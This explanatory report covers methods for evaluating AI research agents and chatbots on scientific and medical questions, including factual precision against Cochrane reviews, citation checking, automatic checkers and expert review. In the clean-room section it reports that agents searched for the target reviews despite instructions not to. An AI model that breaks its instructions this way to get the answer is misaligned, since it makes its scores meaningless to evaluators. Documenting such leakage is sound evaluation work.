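The doctors who tested this procedure had to check whether each claim matched the review in certainty as well as content. Under their guidelines, a review's finding that a drug may reduce pain does not support the claim "the drug reduces pain". Fact-by-fact scoring can therefore catch some overconfidence that an exam question would miss.

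SciConBench's formula for factual precision includes an extra deduction for contradictions:

precision = (supported facts ÷ all facts) × (1 − contradicted facts ÷ all facts)

Suppose an answer about the insomnia therapy contains ten facts. The review supports six, does not mention three, and contradicts one, the claim that the evidence is high-quality. Precision is 0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.54, compared with 0.60 without the extra deduction for the contradicted fact.

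To measure factual recall, the judge looks for each fact from the authors' conclusions in the AI system's answer. If the answer contains half of them, recall is 0.50. With a precision of 0.54, F1 is then 2 × 0.54 × 0.50 ÷ (0.54 + 0.50), or about 0.52.

The formula gives every fact equal weight. In an answer with 30 facts, of which 16 are supported and none contradicted, precision is 0.53. If one of the 16 is contradicted instead, precision falls to 0.48. The deduction is the same whether the system gets a minor side effect wrong or tells the reader that a life-saving treatment does not work.

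### Why the test needs a clean room

Leakage is a serious risk in this test because Cochrane publishes its conclusions online. In *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, Jung recalls seeing in the logs that the agents were searching for the Cochrane reviews despite instructions not to.

The team therefore built a *clean room*, a set of tools that let the agent search Google, look for papers and open web pages, but remove the target review and pages that reveal its conclusions. The paper search also excludes anything published after the review. In a validation test, the filters caught every copy of the target reviews, and about 93% of what they blocked was correctly blocked. During the benchmark, they were triggered in half of o3-deep-research's Google searches and 82% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

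Some leakage may remain, because a news story can paraphrase a review without naming it. The clean room is also less strict for Perplexity's agents, which use the company's own search engine. For these agents, the team could only set a date limit and block up to 20 addresses per question.

Search filters cannot prevent contamination, so Jung and colleagues limited the main comparison to the 268 reviews that Cochrane published after the end of January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models compared.

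### Scores with and without the review

These are the average F1 scores of six of the systems on the 268 reviews, from the first half of 2026:

| System | No web access | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | Not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | Not tested | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
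| Sonar Reasoning Pro | Not tested | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

Every system scored lower in the clean room. The F1 of OpenAI's o3-deep-research fell by a third, far more than the inflation of up to 4% that Wang and colleagues estimated for medical multiple-choice tests. An agent that finds a Cochrane review gets most of the facts it needs, compared with a single mark for finding the right letter on a multiple-choice question.

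In the first column, GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 from memory alone, almost the same as the best agent in the clean room. A sample of this size can't reliably detect differences below about 0.037. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.091 from the open web and lost nearly all of it with the filters on. For these models, most of the benefit of searching seems to have come from finding the finished review.

A published F1 is the average of the individual answers' F1 scores, so it is usually lower than an F1 calculated from average precision and average recall. For o3-deep-research in the clean room, average precision was 0.441 and average recall was 0.342, which would give an F1 of 0.385, but the published F1 is 0.337. The published figure is lower because an answer that does well on one measure and badly on the other gets a low F1, even if another answer has the opposite weakness.

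Which column matters depends on the user's question. Someone asking about a treatment that Cochrane has already reviewed wants the system to find the review, so blocking it would make no sense. The clean-room score is more relevant to topics that nobody has reviewed, where the system has to weigh the trials itself.

Newer models have done better. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 in the clean room, and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash scored 0.324. Of the seven models in that round, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall (0.481) but the lowest precision (0.264), and its F1 was 0.312.

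The September round used a different set of 185 reviews, so GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.411 is not strictly comparable with o3-deep-research's earlier 0.337. Kimi K3 scored 0.308 on 100 of the earlier reviews and 0.323 on the later ones. This rough comparison, based on one model, suggests the two sets were about equally hard. If so, most of GPT-6.1 Sol's lead reflects a better system.

The project's live dashboard, SciConBench, makes such comparisons more systematically. Each month it adds newly published reviews and tests the latest model from each of seven laboratories, along with three control models that stay the same. The models also answer a fixed core set of questions. If the controls all score lower on one month's reviews, those reviews were probably harder.

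### Google's AI answers and OpenEvidence

Most people do not use a research agent inside a test harness, so Jung and colleagues put the same 268 questions to three products, without the clean room. Google AI Overview is the summary that appears above some search results, AI Mode is Google's conversational search, and OpenEvidence is a service for clinicians.

| Product | Precision | Recall | F1 | Facts contradicted | Answers with at least one contradicted fact |
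|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 3.0% | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 5.5% | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 6.2% | 59.0% |

The last two columns can both be right because the answers are long. OpenEvidence's answers contained at least 28 facts on average. If each fact independently had a 3% chance of contradicting the review, 57% of 28-fact answers would contain a contradiction (1 − 0.97²⁸). The actual share was slightly lower.

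The share of answers with a contradiction is a poor way to rank systems, because an answer that states more facts has more chances to include a mistake. DR Tulu, a small open research agent, had the lowest F1 of any system in the clean room (0.145) but also the lowest share of contradictory answers (44.8%). With open web access, GPT-5.1 had the highest share (84.0%), although a smaller proportion of its individual facts were contradicted (4.3% versus DR Tulu's 5.3%). It wrote more than three times as many facts per answer as DR Tulu.

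The higher figure still matters to a reader who relies on the whole answer. A doctor who reads 28 statements, knowing that about one conflicts with the best available review, has no easy way to tell which one.

The team attributes the products' errors to poor synthesis rather than missing information, because the products could have found the reviews online. That is plausible, but the audit does not show whether Google's software or OpenEvidence opened the right review before answering.

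The audit's questions were also more like a researcher's questions than most patients'. They specified the kind of patient, the treatment and sometimes the comparison, and came with a standard instruction to write a paragraph on the strengths, limitations and contradictions of the evidence. Everyday questions are often vaguer and more personal, so the products' accuracy on them could be higher or lower than in the audit.

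### Reversed effects and overstated certainty

The team read 30 of the AI-written conclusions closely to find the errors. One common error was getting the direction of an effect wrong. For example, o3-deep-research reported that large trials of early open surgery for bleeding inside the brain had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery, but the Cochrane review had concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths.

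In this example, the agent wrote about early open surgery, while the Cochrane conclusion covers surgery to remove the clot in general, so both statements could be true. A patient who read only the agent's statement would still get the wrong impression of surgery as a whole.

Other answers misjudged the strength of the evidence. Gemini 3 Pro called the DASH diet, which doctors recommend for high blood pressure, a "powerful intervention" against cardiovascular disease and cited "high-quality evidence". Cochrane's reviewers considered the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive and rated the evidence as low to very low certainty. Systems also described well-supported findings as weak.

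A third problem was a lack of detail. Sonar Reasoning Pro's answer about programmes for children under ten with obesity described "modest but clinically meaningful" reductions in body mass index and consistent improvements in activity and diet. The corresponding part of the Cochrane conclusion was the narrower and more cautious finding that the programmes may slightly improve quality of life. General statements like those in the agent's answer can hide that a treatment helps with one outcome but not another.

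Most of these problems seem to have arisen after the search. Of 20 randomly chosen logs, 18 contained failures in putting the evidence together, and only six contained failures in finding or selecting it. Some agents turned "insufficient" evidence into a claim that a treatment works, even after retrieving the Cochrane review. Others reported precise effect sizes that were not in any source they had found. If this small sample is typical, better search tools alone will not solve the problem.

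### A fact missing from the review may still be true

In the clean room, the judge labelled 45.0% of o3-deep-research's facts as supported, 6.3% as contradicted and 48.7% as not supported. If the judge labelled the first two groups correctly, between 45% and about 94% of the agent's statements are true, depending on how many in the last group are true. Precision against a review is the same across that whole range.

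Many of the unsupported facts are probably true, given how the test was designed. The systems were told to discuss gaps in the evidence and say what further research would help, and a review's summary may not make the same points. The answers were also much longer than the reference conclusions. GPT-5.1 wrote about 53 facts per answer in the clean room, while the reference conclusions contained between ten and eleven on average.

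The team also gave the judge only the abstract and plain-language summary of each review, because Cochrane keeps some full reviews behind a paywall. A correct detail that appears only in the main text, such as the result for a particular group of patients, could therefore count as unsupported. The doctors whose labels were used to check the judge had read the full reviews.

Newer evidence can count against a system too. The search for trials for the insomnia review took place in April 2025, so an agent could lose precision for using a good trial from August. Reviews also reflect their authors' judgement and may lean towards research from Western countries, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge.

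The result can depend a lot on which source the facts are checked against. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports that one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the Overviews' own sources. When facts in AI Overviews were checked against Cochrane reviews, 42.1% were unsupported and another 5.5% were contradicted. The two checks used different searches as well as different standards. A summary can follow its own sources faithfully and still say things that a systematic review does not.

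This objection applies less to recall. Cochrane reviewers chose which points to put in their conclusions, so a system that leaves out most of them has given an incomplete answer, even if the rest is accurate. Google AI Overview covered about a third of the reference facts, and OpenEvidence covered about half.

### How far the judge can be trusted

A doctor took about six minutes to check one fact. The main comparison produced roughly 139,000 facts that needed checking for precision, which would take one doctor about 14,000 hours, or seven years of full-time work. The LLM judge takes two seconds and costs about a third of a cent per fact.

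To test the judge, two doctors independently labelled 129 facts for precision and 119 for recall, and a third settled their disagreements. On precision, the two doctors' agreement with each other was moderate, with a kappa of 0.519, and the judge's kappa with them averaged 0.512. On recall, where the doctors only had to decide whether an answer contained a fact, their kappa was 0.658 and the judge's average was 0.695.

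Some disagreements were about how literally to read an answer. One reference fact was that extra rehabilitation may help people after a stroke. An AI system had written that higher doses and intensities of therapy generally lead to better movement in the later stages of recovery. One doctor thought this covered the reference fact, but the other doctor and the judge did not. Agreement improved after the doctors discussed their first batch, with kappa on precision rising from 0.423 to 0.569, so part of the disagreement came from the guidelines rather than the evidence.

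The judge matched the doctors' level of agreement but still got some facts wrong. Against the final labels, it was right on 83.0% of facts for precision and 90.3% for recall. These figures are probably slightly too high. For the precision task, the team tried 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings, and reported the best one's score on the same facts used to choose it. Two versions that differed from it only in having slightly more or less randomness were right on 78% and 79% of facts.

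When scoring recall, the judge mostly erred by missing facts that were in the answers. The published figures imply that it missed nine of the 45 reference facts that the doctors had found in the answers, and wrongly credited only two of the other 68. If its error rates were the same throughout the test, o3-deep-research's clean-room recall would be about 0.41 instead of 0.342, and OpenEvidence's would be about 0.66 instead of 0.541. This correction is rough because it depends on nine errors, but it suggests that the systems cover more of the facts than their scores indicate. Even so, the best agent in the first round would leave out more than half of them.

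The judge could also be too literal when scoring precision. Both doctors accepted a statement that antibiotics do not meaningfully shorten symptoms in children with acute upper respiratory infections or sinus inflammation, but the judge rejected it because the review used different terms for the illness and the outcome.

Contradictions are harder to assess because the doctors' sample contained only 19. The share of answers with at least one contradiction is also very sensitive to false alarms. If the judge wrongly labelled as contradictions 2% of the facts that do not contradict the review, it would flag 43% of 28-fact answers that contained no contradictions (1 − 0.98²⁸). The sample has slightly more than 100 facts that do not contradict the review, too few to rule out a 2% false-alarm rate even if the judge labelled all of them correctly. The examples above show that real contradictions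 occur, but the 50.8% figure for OpenEvidence is much less certain than reporting it to one decimal place implies.

### What score would an expert get?

Jung and colleagues have no independent human baseline because a Cochrane review can take more than two years to produce. Instead, they scored the review authors' conclusions from 100 reviews as if an AI system had written them. These conclusions scored 0.95, compared with 0.411 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

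The result shows that the scoring software loses little when an answer uses the review's own words, but not how it would score an equally good answer in different words. The judge missed one in five of the facts that doctors had found in the AI systems' answers, so a complete and accurate paraphrase might have a recall of only about 0.80. An expert who wrote their own conclusion from the same trials would probably score even lower, because experts differ about which outcomes to mention and how strongly to word them.

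A cheaper experiment than a second Cochrane review could narrow the range. Doctors could read the abstract of a review, then answer its question in a paragraph from memory. Their scores would show how many points the test deducts for wording and selection when the writer knows the right answer. A second group could spend a day with the clean-room search tools and no access to the review. If this group scored around 0.4, the best AI systems would be performing as well as a doctor with limited time. A score of 0.7 would mean that doctors still do better under those conditions.

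## Checking whether citations exist and support the claim

A Cochrane review gives graders a trusted text to check an answer against, but most scientific questions have no such review. Readers then depend on the answer's own citations, which can go wrong in several ways. Here is an invented sentence:

> Nettle tea lowers blood pressure by 8 points (Brandt and Osei, 2019).

The first step is to look for the paper in a catalogue of publications. If it isn't listed, the model probably invented it, as Galactica often did. If it is listed, the next step is to confirm that it is the work described, because a model can give a real title the wrong authors or link to an unrelated paper. Suppose that Brandt and Osei did publish a paper in 2019, that its details match the citation, and that it reports a trial of nettle tea.

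Someone then has to read the source to check that it supports the claim. In the trial, 40 people with high blood pressure drank nettle tea or a placebo for four weeks. Blood pressure fell by 8 points with the tea and by 6 with the placebo. The source does not support the AI's sentence, which attributes the whole fall to the tea and omits that everyone in the trial had high blood pressure. An accurate sentence would say that, in a small trial of people with high blood pressure, the fall was 2 points larger with the tea than with the placebo.

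The last step is to check whether the source is reliable. Suppose the journal retracted the paper in 2022 because its authors could not produce their data, and a later trial of 900 people found no effect. The corrected sentence would still describe the paper accurately, but the paper would be poor evidence about tea.

Software can do the first two steps by looking up records. The third requires a judgement about meaning, and the fourth requires knowledge of other research. Most of the scores below measure the third step.

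### How OpenScholar finds and cites papers

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes both a system that uses published papers to answer scientific questions and a benchmark for testing it. The work comes from the University of Washington and the research institute Ai2. *Nature* published the journal version in February 2026, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026).

OpenScholar searches a store of 45 million open-access papers, split into 250-word passages. Its retriever turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picks the 100 passages closest to the question. OpenScholar also adds papers from a keyword search and a web search of academic sites.

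The retriever processes the question and the passages separately, so it returns a lot of irrelevant text. A second program, the reranker, reads the question together with each passage and scores the passage's relevance. The software also takes into account how often other papers have cited the source, and keeps at most three passages per paper. For a question that needs several papers, it sends the ten best passages to the language model.

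The model drafts an answer with numbered citations to those passages. It then writes up to three comments on its own draft, such as a suggestion to cover another type of experiment. If a comment identifies a gap, the software searches again before the model revises the draft. Finally, the same model checks that every statement needing a source has one and adds missing citations.

The team tested two main versions, one using GPT-4o and the other a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained for the task. Reranking mattered most for citations. The GPT-4o version's citation score on computer science questions fell from 39.5 to 22.9 out of 100 without reranking, and to 30.6 without the final check. The small model cited slightly better without the step in which it criticized its own draft (50.2 versus 47.9).

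### The ScholarQABench questions

The benchmark, ScholarQABench, has 2,967 new questions that usually require several papers to answer. For 108 of them, researchers wrote full answers with citations, taking nearly an hour per answer. Another 100, in computer science, have rubrics. The remaining 2,759, in biomedicine and neuroscience, have no reference answers, so they can test only citations.

A program scores the citations in two ways. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that have citations supporting them, out of all sentences that need a source. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their sentence and are needed there. Citation F1 combines the two into one score.

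ScholarQABench's citation recall scores are not comparable with those of AutoSurvey, which Zhang and colleagues describe. If ten sentences need a source, six have one, and the source supports the sentence in five cases, citation recall is 50% in ScholarQABench, which counts all ten sentences, but 83% in AutoSurvey, which counts only the six with a source.

### Invented references

For comparison, the team asked models without search to answer the questions and list the papers they had used. These are the shares of listed papers that did not exist:

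| Model | Computer science | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| OpenScholar (8B) | 0% | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-4o's range as 78% to 90%, which is lower than the paper's own figure for biomedicine. University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) repeats the abstract's range. The results are for models from 2024 that had to name papers from memory, so they do not show how often a current chatbot with web search invents a reference.

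Newer models may still invent many citations when answering from memory. In *Zero hallucinated citations*, Koellinger and Ugot report that GPT-5.2 invented 59% of the papers it cited when answering 100 ScholarQABench questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 invented 62%. They were promoting their own product, SciWeave, which invented none, so these figures need independent confirmation.

OpenScholar's result is zero because it cites passages that the software has already found. This takes care of the first step in the nettle tea example, but the model can still misreport what a passage says.

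### Why experts can prefer the answer with worse citations

Asai's team also had 16 scientists compare AI answers with the 108 human-written ones. Nobody judged answers to their own questions. The table sets their preferences beside the citation scores for the same questions:

| System | Citation F1 | Preferred the AI answer | Tie | Preferred the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 0.7 | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
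| OpenScholar (8B) | 42.8 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 37.5 | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

The version the scientists liked most had less accurate citations than the small model. GPT-4o without search won nearly a third of its comparisons, although almost none of its citations supported the text.

The scientists spent an average of five minutes on each comparison, too little time to open and read every cited paper. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the scientists may have concentrated on the writing instead of checking facts and citations. In a sample of 59 written explanations, the scientists gave coverage as a key reason for their preference in 29% and mentioned citations in only 9%.

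Length could also have influenced the scientists, since OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones. For 50 questions, the team shortened the GPT-4o version's answers to about the length of the human ones. Scientists still preferred the shortened answers or called a tie in 75% of cases, close to the 77% for the full-length answers, so length does not explain the result.

According to the university's announcement, OpenScholar cites sources as accurately as human experts. In the preprint, this is true of the 8B version, which often matched or beat the experts, but the GPT-4o version did slightly worse. The expert-level citation accuracy and the 70% preference rate therefore come from different versions of the system.

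A citation F1 of about 43 also sounds low for expert-level work. It is low partly because the scoring checks each sentence alone and may mark a sentence as unsupported when its source appears in the next one. PaperQA2, a rival system, scored 47.2 on the same questions, but its answers were often brief and cited fewer papers.

### Where research agents lose their citations

Deep research systems divide the work among several AI agents, each of which passes text to the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced citation errors through three open-source systems on 20 research tasks. In each system, a searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator produces the final report. One system also has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

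Suppose a researcher's note about nettle tea correctly gives a difference of 2 points and cites source 4. The orchestrator might change the figure to 8, which is a hallucination. It might also keep the figure but drop the citation, or combine the note with another and cite only one of the two sources. If the note had no citation to begin with, the orchestrator should not have used it.

| System | Sentences their citations support | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that are hallucinations |
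|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most errors were missing or incomplete citations, so a low score does not mean that most of the report was made up. For AI-Q, 41% of sentences failed. If each failed sentence had one error, about 13% of all sentences contained a hallucination. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

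The share of errors attributed to the orchestrator is probably too high, because the tracing starts with the final report and stops at the first agent found to have made an error. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error. When Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q's agents separately, the researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%.

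Agents that summarised one document at a time were much more reliable. The team therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator short extracts from the sources instead of the researcher's notes. In a separate experiment, they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. Each change raised citation recall by about five points, from 64.5% to nearly 70%, without lowering the reports' quality scores. The standard errors were three to four points, so these gains are uncertain.

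These results also depend on an LLM judge. It gave the same verdict as human reviewers on 76% of 50 sentences.

### How far to trust an automatic checker

A different checker might have produced very different figures. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five automatic checkers on the same AI-written answers. The share of citations marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the checker.

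The team also tested the checkers on 208 biomedical claims that people had labelled. AttrScore, the program behind OpenScholar's citation scores, accepted 90% of the supported claims but also 46% of the unsupported ones. The strictest checker accepted only 3% of the unsupported claims, but it rejected 75% of the supported ones. Much of the 18% may therefore be good citations.

Three checkers reviewed 300 sentences from the AI-written answers. They mostly agreed on which citations supported the claims but rarely on which to flag. Of the citations that one checker flagged, another accepted between 60% and 80%. An editor who reviewed only one checker's list would therefore miss many of the citations that the others flagged.

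Goo and colleagues use *conformal prediction* to propose a flagging rule with a statistical guarantee. Suppose people have identified 99 citations that do not support their sentences. The checker scores each one, with lower scores meaning less support, and the software sorts the scores from lowest to highest. It then flags any new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the 99, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so the rule has at least a 90% chance of catching it. The guarantee holds even with a mediocre checker, although a worse one will flag more good citations too.

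The guarantee holds only for cases of the same kind as those used to set the threshold. The team used passages from the right paper that did not contain the answer, which are fairly easy to reject. The rule caught 90% of similar cases, as promised, but only 37% of harder cases, in which people had judged that a paper did not support a biomedical claim. Resetting the threshold with harder examples restores the guarantee, but people then have to review more citations.

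### Checking statements against the web

A citation check can miss false statements that have no citation. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts checkable statements from a report, searches the web for evidence on each one and labels it right, wrong or unknown. The study applied this method to 900 reports from nine commercial systems, collected between August and November 2025. The 100 tasks covered ten areas, including health, science, finance and sport.

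The share of statements judged right ranged from 58.9% for Perplexity to 82.3% for Manus, with the other seven systems between 60% and 77%. These are the average counts per report for four of them:

| System | Statements | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 19.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 76.6% |
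| Manus | 57.9 | 47.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82.3% |

If all the unknown statements were true, Perplexity's figure would be 85%.

A system can raise its score by making fewer claims. If Perplexity's average report left out 15 of its unknown statements, its share of correct statements would rise from 59% to 78%, even though the report would contain no more correct statements than before. DeepSeek and Gemini have almost the same share of correct statements, but Gemini's reports contain more than three times as many of them. DeepSeek's reports contain few wrong statements because they are short. Wrong statements make up 7.2% of all its statements, compared with 4.8% of Gemini's.

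Making fewer claims does not guarantee a higher score, since Gemini made the most claims and came second. But the score has to be read alongside what the report covers, because Manus got the highest share right and had the second-lowest rating for overall quality, which an LLM judge scored separately.

The software agreed with human experts on 73% of 80 statements when "wrong" and "unknown" were counted as one category. That agreement is too low to rank DeepSeek, Gemini and OpenAI's system, whose scores differ by less than half a point. Wang and colleagues re-examined 20 disagreements and sided with the software in 70% of them, but their expert had help from another AI model.

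### When the source is wrong

An answer can pass all these citation checks and still be false. It may cite an early result from a few patients that larger trials later overturned, or cite one favourable study and ignore five that found no effect. In OpenScholar's human evaluation, scientists complained that some cited papers were outdated or less relevant than better-known work. A program that compares one sentence with one passage cannot detect these problems, because the evidence against the sentence is in other papers.

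A cited article may exist but have been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three downloadable models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles, without web access. The share wrongly described as not retracted was 82% for GPT OSS 120B, 84% for Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1 72B. When a model correctly identified a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason for it.

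The models rarely made the opposite mistake. Among 34,070 articles in good standing, Thelwall found only 28 false claims of retraction based on titles and abstracts. This low count is weak evidence that the models can recognize retracted papers, because a program that always answered "not retracted" would be right about 99.5% of the whole collection and would miss every retracted paper.

Models can also repeat a claim without properly accounting for later corrections or retractions. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) shows OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, confidently giving such an answer. This single example does not provide an error rate.

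Neither study measures how often AI answers with citations rely on retracted papers. The models in Thelwall's study had to recall a paper's status from memory, but a research agent can look it up. The agent might find the retraction notice and leave the paper out, or it might retrieve an old copy without the notice and cite it. Researchers could test this by asking questions for which a retracted paper is among the top search results, then counting how many answers use it without a warning.

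Software that checks whether cited papers exist could also check them against a list of retractions, but no such list covers papers that are merely weak or out of date. Without a retraction notice, a reviewer judging the nettle tea claim would have to know about the trial of 900 people, which the answer did not cite.

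## Review by specialists, and how reliable the reviewers are

Specialist review can catch errors that citation checks miss, because people who know the field read and grade whole answers. But specialists miss errors too, and recent studies have measured how many.

### Designing a blind review

A sound review starts with questions that specialists write from their own work before they see any answers. Someone else then removes the systems' names from the answers, puts them into the same format and shuffles them. The reviewers use a rubric written in advance, so they can't adjust the standard to suit an answer they like. At least two people grade each answer separately. The organisers decide beforehand how to settle disagreements, for example by asking a third person to choose and give a reason. Averaging the grades is a poor rule for factual claims, because it gives partial credit to a claim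 that one reviewer accepts even when the other knows of a trial that refutes it.

Even with these precautions, specialists can write faulty questions, as the physicists found when they audited CMT-Benchmark. A reviewer may also recognise a system from its writing. In a 2024 comparison of research proposals by people and AI, which Zhang and colleagues describe, the organisers put all the proposals into one style before the blind grading.

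### Six systems and 67 questions on superconductivity

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance. Most work only in extreme cold, but some copper compounds called cuprates still superconduct at about −140 °C, and physicists disagree about why. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI systems know the research on cuprates. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2026.

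Twelve experts wrote 67 questions, some with agreed answers and some still in dispute. They also chose 15 review articles, and the team used the references in those articles to build a library of 1,726 papers, nearly all on experiments. In December 2024, the team put the questions to six systems. ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5 could search the web. The other two used the library: NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions about documents the user supplies, and a custom system that could show figures from the papers.

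The experts did not know which system had written each answer. They graded each one 2 (good), 1 (acceptable) or 0 (bad) on several criteria. Nine experts graded the text, each taking some of the questions, and two graded the images. The team kept a grade only if the same expert had graded all six systems on that question and criterion, so a harsh grader could not lower the scores of just one system.

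| Criterion | What a good answer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Gives several views where the field disagrees | NotebookLM first; Gemini and the custom system also in the top three |
| Comprehensiveness | Leaves out no known experimental facts | NotebookLM first; Gemini and the custom system also in the top three |
| Evidence | Relies on trustworthy experiments and cites them | NotebookLM first |
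| Succinctness | Is brief and clear | Published accounts differ |
| Images | Shows data that support the answer | The custom system beat Perplexity, the only other system graded |

The preprint gives NotebookLM a marginal lead on succinctness. But in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, Venugopalan and Kim (2026), who co-wrote the preprint, call it the least succinct of the six.

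NotebookLM's lead was clearest for balance, where the *p*-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if two systems were equally good) was below 0.001 against every other system. For evidence, the *p*-values against ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini were between 0.01 and 0.04, which is weak support for a lead when a study makes so many comparisons.

### How much did the library help?

Guo and colleagues conclude that answering from a curated library improved the answers. NotebookLM's results fit this, but it had other advantages. The team had told it to summarise the major perspectives and write for a reader with a physics PhD, and they report no such instructions for the web systems. Its clearest lead was therefore on something it had been told to do. It could also read 961 papers that were not openly available, which the team had obtained from publishers, so some of the gain may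 come from access rather than careful selection.

The custom system had the same library and came second overall, but it seems to have done badly on evidence. Its grades differed far more clearly from NotebookLM's than those of ChatGPT, Perplexity or Gemini did, and they also differed from those three systems' grades. Since NotebookLM came first, the custom system must have ranked below all three. The team attributes the system's weaker text answers to a simple search method. A better way to test the library would be to give one model the same instructions with and without it.

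All six systems gave satisfactory answers to questions whose answer was a specific number, such as the chemical composition at which the electronic structure of one cuprate changes. They did worse when the evidence was scattered. One question asked what evidence supports the idea that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a change of phase at absolute zero that might explain their odd behaviour. The experts expected ten lines of evidence, and the best answers gave only a few. Some of the papers missing from the answers were in the library but never used the term "quantum critical point", so the systems that relied on matching text missed a connection that a physicist would have seen.

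The systems also made poor use of data in figures. Vortices in these materials are whirlpools of current around a magnetic field. When asked how large they are, neither system that could show images found the one the experts wanted, whose scale bar shows a width of about ten nanometres. Another problem was that the web systems cited popular articles and presented speculation without caveats.

### Turning climate experts' judgments into rubrics

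The superconductivity experts used the same criteria for every question. Huebscher, Mach and colleagues (2025) produced a separate rubric for each question in *CLINB*, a climate-science benchmark, by asking people to compare answers and explain their choices.

The questions came from the logs of a climate chatbot. Six senior academics, five of them climate scientists, chose about 30 for each of six topics. A larger group, mostly PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, wrote answers with AI help. Including answers that AI wrote alone or merged from the others, there were 1,330. The reviewers compared answers in pairs, never judging their own, and made 8,654 judgments, about two per pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the rubrics from these judgments and the reasons given for them, and the senior academics revised the drafts.

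One question was about the CESM1 Large Ensemble, a set of repeated climate simulations, and the models it uses. The answer with the most votes named the wrong atmosphere model, CAM4 instead of CAM5. Other reviewers had noticed this error and cited it as a reason for their choices, so technical accuracy became a separate criterion in the rubric.

The senior academics found the draft rubrics impressive but sometimes shallow. One about limiting global warming omitted scenarios in which temperatures pass the target and later fall back. Some drafts also reflected the overconfidence of the published literature, where positive findings are over-represented, or took no account of bad framing in the question. The academics' revisions barely changed the systems' overall scores, although a missing criterion could matter greatly for a single answer.

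Huebscher and colleagues then had an LLM judge and human reviewers compare answers from newer models. They converted the results to Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a lead of 100 points usually means winning about 64% of comparisons:

| Source of the answers | LLM judge | Experts | Senior academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1150 | 906 | 1040 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 | 1115 | 1149 |
| o3 | 1018 | 950 | 959 |
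| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 | 1015 | 943 |
| People with AI help | 945 | 1015 | 910 |

GPT-5 would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro about 74% of the time by the judge's ratings, but would lose about 65% of the time by the experts' ratings. The team suspects that the experts had grown used to Gemini's style from working with a Gemini assistant and reading many of its answers. The experts also marked GPT-5 down for having no images, which the senior academics thought less important. Hiding the systems' names doesn't stop reviewers from preferring a familiar style or answers with images.

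The senior academics mostly sided with the judge, but this is weaker support than it seems. They reviewed only 72 comparisons, selected from cases where the judge and the experts had disagreed, and their ratings have margins of error of more than 100 points. They had also approved the rubrics the judge used.

The models ran without web search and often invented references. About a quarter of the web addresses that o3 gave did not exist. When the team stopped telling the judge to discount claims with invalid evidence, o3's rating rose from 1019 to 1321, which put it in first place.

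### Testing specialists with hidden answers

A rubric cannot help if the reviewer misses a false statement. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how often specialists miss false statements by adding claims with known answers to the specialists' work.

The specialists were PhD-level researchers in fields such as public health and control theory. Each proposed questions in an area where they had published as first author, and deep research agents wrote reports on those questions. The specialists picked the three reports they felt most confident about and checked about 40 claims in each against the scientific literature.

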